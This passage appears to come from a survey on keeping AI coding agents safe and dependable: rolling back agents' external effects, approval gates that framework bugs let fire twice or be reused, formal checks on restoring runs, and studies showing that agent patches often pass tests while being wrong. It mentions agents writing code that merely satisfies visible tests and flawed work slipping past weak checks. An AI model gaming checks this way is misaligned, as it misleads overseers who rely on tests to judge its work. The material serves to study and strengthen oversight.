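Guo and colleagues' Planarian system combines local snapshots with compensating actions, so one rollback covers both the sandbox and a remote database. It saves the sandbox's files with ZFS and its memory with CRIU. A proxy passes messages between the agent and the database.

Suppose the wholesaler keeps the stock table in a remote database and the agent sets every reorder level to zero. The proxy expands the agent's one statement into three:

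1. Copy the rows that the statement will change, with their old values.
2. Run the statement.
3. Record which rows it affected.

The three run as a single transaction, so the database cannot make the change without also saving what the proxy needs to reverse it. The proxy then adds a compensating action to an undo log.

Before taking a snapshot, Planarian waits for commands and requests to finish, then freezes the sandbox's programs. It saves the files, the memory, and the current position in the sequence of requests. To return to that snapshot, it stops the sandbox, applies the compensating actions for all later requests in reverse order, and restores the files and then the memory.

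The order in which changes are undone matters. Suppose the agent changed a reorder level from 5 to 0 and then from 0 to 8. Undoing the newest change first sets the level to 0 and then to 5, its original value. Undoing the oldest first would set it to 5 and then to 0.

Guo and colleagues measured the overhead by recording an agent's requests on 50 tasks with a PostgreSQL database and replaying them with a snapshot after every request. Snapshots and rollbacks added 3% to the total time. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but these requests were so short that the extra time accounted for less than 0.3% of the total. Because the test replayed recorded requests, it measured only the added time, not whether being able to undo remote changes helps agents complete more database tasks.

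The prototype can reverse only SQL statements, and the proxy refuses any request that it cannot reverse. The wholesaler's agent could not pay through the proxy until someone wrote rules that paired each charge with a refund. The agent also has to send every request through the proxy, because Planarian has no record of changes made by a script that contacts the database directly.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the same data. Suppose the agent changes an item's stock from 20 to 25, and then a customer buys two, leaving 23. A rollback restores the saved value of 20, but the correct figure is 18 because the customer still expects the two items.

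Planarian can also copy a sandbox so that an agent can try two approaches in parallel. Undoing changes is even harder in this case because both copies would use the same remote database, so reverting one copy's changes could damage the other's work. Planarian therefore blocks the new copy from using the proxy unless the database can create separate branches of its data, as Neon and Dolt can.

### Holding effects back until someone approves

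A harness can avoid much of this problem by delaying outside requests. It puts each payment or email in a queue and releases it only when the work has passed its checks or a person has approved it. If the harness restores a snapshot before then, it can discard the queued requests.

Delaying a request does not work when the agent needs the response before it can continue. The wholesaler's agent needs an answer from the payment company to confirm that ordering works. If the payment company has a test mode in which no money moves, the agent can use that, although the test system may not behave exactly like the real one.

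The approval also has to take effect only once, even if the run stops while waiting for it. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested this in five frameworks that can pause or save a run and continue it later. Khan used ordinary Python functions in place of a language model so that a model's choices could not affect the main results. Khan also counted outside effects separately from the frameworks' own records.

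| Framework | What happened to completed work |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated after a crash, contrary to its documentation, but not after a normal pause |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated after a restore, contrary to its documentation |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated with one way of pausing, as its documentation warns, but not with another |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Not repeated after a crash during a step, but only because the run could not resume |
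| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not repeated after a restore |

CrewAI's repeated step would be especially hard to notice. CrewAI rebuilt its saved state from the beginning, so a counter in that state ended at the correct value even though the step had run twice. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, but CrewAI's records would have looked correct. The owner would have to check the payment company's records to find the duplicate charge.

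Khan stopped the LangGraph process after each of the five saves in a two-step job. The first four stops left the job incomplete, and LangGraph repeated finished work after each one. When someone approved an action, then went back to the same saved point and rejected the action, LangGraph reused the earlier approval. This happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models.

Two processes can also act on the same approval, for example if a restarted server and its replacement both try to continue a paused job. With LangGraph, the approved action ran twice in all ten trials with two processes, and sixteen times with sixteen processes. Another process can repeat the approved step until the first process finishes it, which takes about a minute if the step waits a minute for a model.

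Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database, which accepts only one claim. An early version checked for a conflict when LangGraph saved the person's answer, but the second process had already run the action by the time it received an error. After the check was moved to the point where LangGraph loads the saved run, the action ran once in each of ten trials. The repair is off by default because inspecting a paused run can also claim the approval.

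Khan also ran a similar job on DBOS, an engine that records the result of each step in a database and reuses it after a crash. DBOS passed every test but took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval. The extra time is probably acceptable for a payment that has been waiting for a person to approve it.

Many of Khan's tests started from bugs that users had reported, so they show that these faults exist in particular versions but don't measure how often users encounter them.

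### Rules for resuming a run

Khan also proposes six rules that a framework should follow when it resumes a run:

- The run continues from the last saved point.
- Each outside effect happens at most once on each branch.
- A different answer on a new branch leads to its own result.
- The framework refuses to save invalid data.
- Each approval counts only once.
- Two recoveries from the same saved record make the same decisions.

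A program checked a model of a framework that follows these rules and found no violation in 7.4 million possible states. A separate machine-checked proof covers models of any size. Both results concern Khan's model, and the tests showed that real frameworks can still break the rules.

Khan also proves that a framework cannot follow all the rules unless it can distinguish a retry from a request for a new branch. Suppose the owner has approved an order, and a second message arrives with the same approval. The message may be an accidental copy, which the framework should ignore, or the owner may want to explore a second branch from the same point, in which case the action should run again. If the two messages are identical, any fixed response is wrong in one of the two cases, and a random guess is still wrong at least half the time in one of them. A request for a new branch therefore needs an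 explicit marker.

### Checking whether a restore is safe

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) address a more general question in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, which has the same lead author as *ACRFence*. They ask whether there is any safe way to continue after a particular restore, branch or merge, given everything the agent has already done.

In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a snapshot, gets approval for one purchase, chooses a supplier and authorizes the payment. It then restores the snapshot to compare another supplier and merges that branch into the current run. If the harness relied only on the restored files, it might ask for a second approval or pay both suppliers.

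The proposed checker uses a record that the agent cannot change. It works out which results the task still requires and lists every sequence of actions that would complete the task within the school's rules. It treats a repeated approval for the same purchase as the existing approval. The checker then removes any sequence that could reach a point where a required result is still possible in principle but there is no permitted way to achieve it. It repeats this until none are left to remove. The harness may allow only the sequences that remain. If none remain, the checker rejects the change and produces a proof that no safe sequence exists.

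The checker repeats the removal step because plans that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a software release must allow for two procedures. The normal one is to approve and then deploy, and the emergency one is to deploy and then file a report. The rules forbid deploying first and approving afterward. If the agent deploys first, the normal procedure can no longer finish, so the checker removes the emergency order. The emergency procedure now has no permitted order, so the checker removes the normal order too and rejects the plan.

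Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to continue exists. They also prove that it needs four kinds of information: the structure of the task and its required results, which calls refer to the same action, what has already been authorized and done, and which rules are in force. Without information about which calls refer to the same action, for example, the checker could not determine whether a restored call to "approve purchase 42" repeats the old approval or needs a new one.

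These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Every outside call has to go through a trusted program that has a complete, finite list of possible calls in advance. The program must update its record and its rules in one indivisible operation, even if the machine crashes. The outside service has to detect repeated requests or be able to report whether it completed them.

The proof assistant Lean verified the central part of the theory, and the rest relies on written proofs. The checker passed all 19 tests and took at most 53.47 milliseconds on accepted cases with up to 128 possible results. These tests covered only the checker, not existing agent frameworks.

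The time needed to list the possible orders can grow quickly when actions may happen in any order. Six such actions have 720 orders, which took about 50 milliseconds to list, but ten have more than 3.6 million. A coding agent's shell commands are also too varied to register in advance. The method therefore suits a short list of outside actions, such as approvals, payments and deployments, better than it suits the agent's work inside the sandbox.

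## Defects in software that passed its checks

A retry loop ends when an attempt passes the acceptance check, even if the attempt is wrong. Suppose the wholesaler checks only that the application starts and that the `reorder_level` column exists. The migration that set every level to zero would pass, the harness would stop, and the wholesaler probably wouldn't notice the mistake until the warehouse ran out of a product.

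### How much accepted work is correct

Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *p*, correct work always passes the check, and wrong work passes with probability *f*. With *p* = 30% and *f* = 10%, 100 attempts contain 30 correct ones, which all pass, and 70 wrong ones, of which 7 pass. The harness accepts 37 attempts, and 30 of them (81%) are correct. In general, the share of accepted work that is correct is

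*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Chance that an attempt is correct | 30% of wrong work passes | 10% passes | 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 59% | 81% | 98% |
| 5% | 15% | 34% | 84% |

A check that works well on easy tasks can therefore accept mostly wrong work on hard ones.

More retries raise the number of accepted attempts but not the share that is correct. If 5% of attempts are correct (*p*) and the checks accept 10% of incorrect ones (*f*), one attempt at each of 100 tasks produces about 5 correct acceptances and 9 or 10 wrong ones. Allowing up to ten attempts per task produces about 27 correct acceptances and 52 wrong ones.

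When tasks differ in difficulty, retrying lowers the share of accepted work that is correct. In the earlier mix, half the tasks have a 90% chance of a correct result per attempt and half have a 10% chance. With *f* still at 10%, 91% of the accepted work is correct after one attempt at each task. If the harness retries until every task passes, the share falls to 76%, because most of the extra acceptances come from the hard tasks.

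The formula also assumes that the check never rejects correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from a pull request can be too strict, because developers write them to validate one particular change. If a check rejected half of all correct attempts, the 81% in the first example would fall to 68%.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) presents PatchDiff, a tool that compares an agent's patch with the original developers' patch and looks for a test on which the two behave differently. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified.

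*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that three systems produced 877 patches that passed a benchmark's selection of the developers' tests. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 of these patches were wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260, including 215 that had passed all of the developers' tests.

A difference in behavior is not always a defect, since the bug report may not specify what should happen. The PatchDiff researchers examined 77 flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. If that sample is typical, between 8% and 28% of all passing patches are both flagged and incorrect, depending on how many of the undecided ones are wrong.

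The program that reads the test results can also be faulty. According to the same review, UTBoost repaired the code that interprets SWE-bench's test logs, and this repair alone changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

Changes that maintainers have accepted can also fail to do what their descriptions claim. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. A test that checks only for correct output would pass on both versions, so it may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the program got faster.

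### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared test results with human judgment twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed needed an average of 26 more minutes of work. All four lacked adequate tests, and one got the core function wrong.

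The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had a larger sample and used four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest as reviewers. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

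Only some of the rejected patches were defective, in that they failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of the same kind, run on newer models. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. The best model at the benchmark's launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

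In one task, Opus 4.8 had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The result currently looks the same to a user, so a test of the program's current behavior would not catch this. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of those warnings will go to the file.

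Cognition, which created the benchmark, sells a coding agent and deliberately chose difficult tasks, so the scores are a poor estimate of how often everyday patches are unacceptable.

### Agents that build on their own code

Most benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it several times as new requirements arrive. One program begins as a search tool for Python files and later has to handle other languages and more complex patterns. The benchmark has 36 such programs with 196 stages in total. The agent never has access to the tests.

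To pass a stage, a program must pass all the tests for that stage and every earlier one. GPT-5.5 passed 14.8% of the stages, the best result in the paper, and no agent completed any program without an error. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, only three more of the 196 stages than GPT-5.5. An early mistake can make a program fail every later stage, which lowers these figures. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.6% of the stages when tests from earlier stages were left out.

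Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already very complex. Each function gets a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity counts the separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. In one program, Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It had written out nearly the same two branches for each of seven command-line options instead of making one helper function.

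On average, verbosity was 44% in the agents' programs and 19% in 473 human Python projects on GitHub, while erosion was 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in the human projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the human projects. This rise is probably the fairer comparison, because mature projects are very different from programs written in a few sessions.

Instructions to avoid bad habits improved the code from the start but mostly did not stop it from getting worse. They cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages the model passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Newer models seem to have improved more on verbosity than on erosion. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 16%, below the human average, but its erosion was still 56%.

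Agents also break code that used to work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) gave agents up to 20 rounds of changes to bring an old version of a project up to the standard of a later one. The developers had taken an average of 233 days to do the same. Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the projects. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. Most models followed formatting and naming rules better than the human developers, but all 20 scored worse than the developers on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

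None of this shows whether messy code makes the next task harder, which Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents do each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from the agent's own. The study used five agent systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table counts a task as solved only if the new tests and all the earlier ones passed.

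| State of the agent's earlier work | Pairs of runs | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% is so low partly because the agent had to repair old failures it hadn't been told about. On the new tests alone, agents still did 7.6 percentage points worse when their earlier work was faulty. In one project, an agent wrote code that split its input into lines incorrectly, then reused that code in the next task. An accepted defect can spoil later work much as an error saved in a snapshot can.

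When the agent's earlier work passed every test, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. This is strong evidence that a good check can make agent-written code dependable enough to build on. However, the tests were hidden from the agents and people had carefully written or checked them, whereas an agent in an ordinary project can only run the tests that exist.

Pan and colleagues also found no link between the complexity of an agent's earlier changes and failure on the next task, which suggests that complexity matters less than the other two benchmarks imply. But their sequences had only three tasks, and the developers' versions of the changes had a median length of 17 lines, so complexity may still cause failures over longer periods.

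### Fixes and reverts in real projects

Whether maintainers merge or reject a change is a rough measure of its quality. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found that only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Later fixes and reverts are more direct evidence, but they reveal only the defects that someone noticed.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later changes that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 merged agent changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Over a somewhat longer period, the agent that made the original change also wrote the fix in 69.6% of fixes to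 ag 
ents' changes. The data come from the first seven months of 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents.

Results for reverts, which remove a change completely, are more mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 26,283 merged pull requests. Maintainers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. But Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes, 5.5%, in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Its mistakes may have been common but small enough to repair, though the two studies cover different sets of changes.

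*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they also submitted more new features in those weeks, and after adjusting for that, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The study could not link each fix to a specific change, so it might have missed a small effect.

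All these rates are far below the share of patches that maintainers rejected in METR's study. Merged changes have already passed whatever review the project does, many are simple, and a badly written change may never need a fix.

### Which checks add information

A second check helps most when it catches mistakes the first one misses, and it doesn't help if both miss the same mistakes. If two checks each let through 10% of wrong work and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of wrong work gets past both. For an agent that is right 5% of the time, adding the second check raises the correct share of accepted work from 34% to 84%.

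**Tests written by the agent.** An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding. FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they have to fail. For example, a test of the wholesaler's automatic reordering should fail on the old application, which cannot reorder anything. This rule catches tests that check nothing new, but it can miss a test that expects the wrong result, because that test can also fail on the old code.

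**Independent and hidden tests.** SlopCodeBench shows how much a narrow set of tests can miss. Its core tests cover only what the requirements state or show explicitly. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests in 69.4% of stages, but passed all of a stage's own tests in only 31.6%. A harness that relied on the core tests would have accepted about 55% of the wrong work, and more than half of the work it accepted would have been wrong. Hiding the tests also prevents the agent from writing code that merely satisfies them.

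Running **the project's full test suite** is usually the easiest check to add, because the tests already exist. In the PatchDiff data, it caught 68 wrong patches that the benchmark had passed.

**Differential testing** runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. In the PatchDiff data, differential testing alone flagged 215 patches, the full test suite alone caught 23, and both caught another 45. The tests have to target the change. Two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none of the differences, although they could run on only a small part of the benchmark.

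Outside a benchmark, there is no correct patch to check against, but comparing the new version of the program with the old one can reveal unintended changes. An established program that does the same job is an even better reference, as GCC was for the agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler.

**Review.** *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, citing the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Those scores are weak support, because METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the same tests. Human review is inconsistent, though, since maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that had already been merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

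A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do, but it proves only the property someone wrote down. A proof that the wholesaler's application never orders a negative quantity would not show that the application handles reorder levels of zero correctly. The proof also has to cover the real code, whereas Khan's proof about resuming runs covers only a model of a framework.

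**Gradual release.** The owner can also run the new version on a small part of the business and compare the results before extending it. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but rare ones take time to appear. If a defect spoils one order in 1,000 and the new version handles 100 orders a day, the chance of seeing a spoiled order is about 10% on the first day and 95% within 30 days. The owner can then go back to the old version, but the spoiled order will already have reached the supplier.
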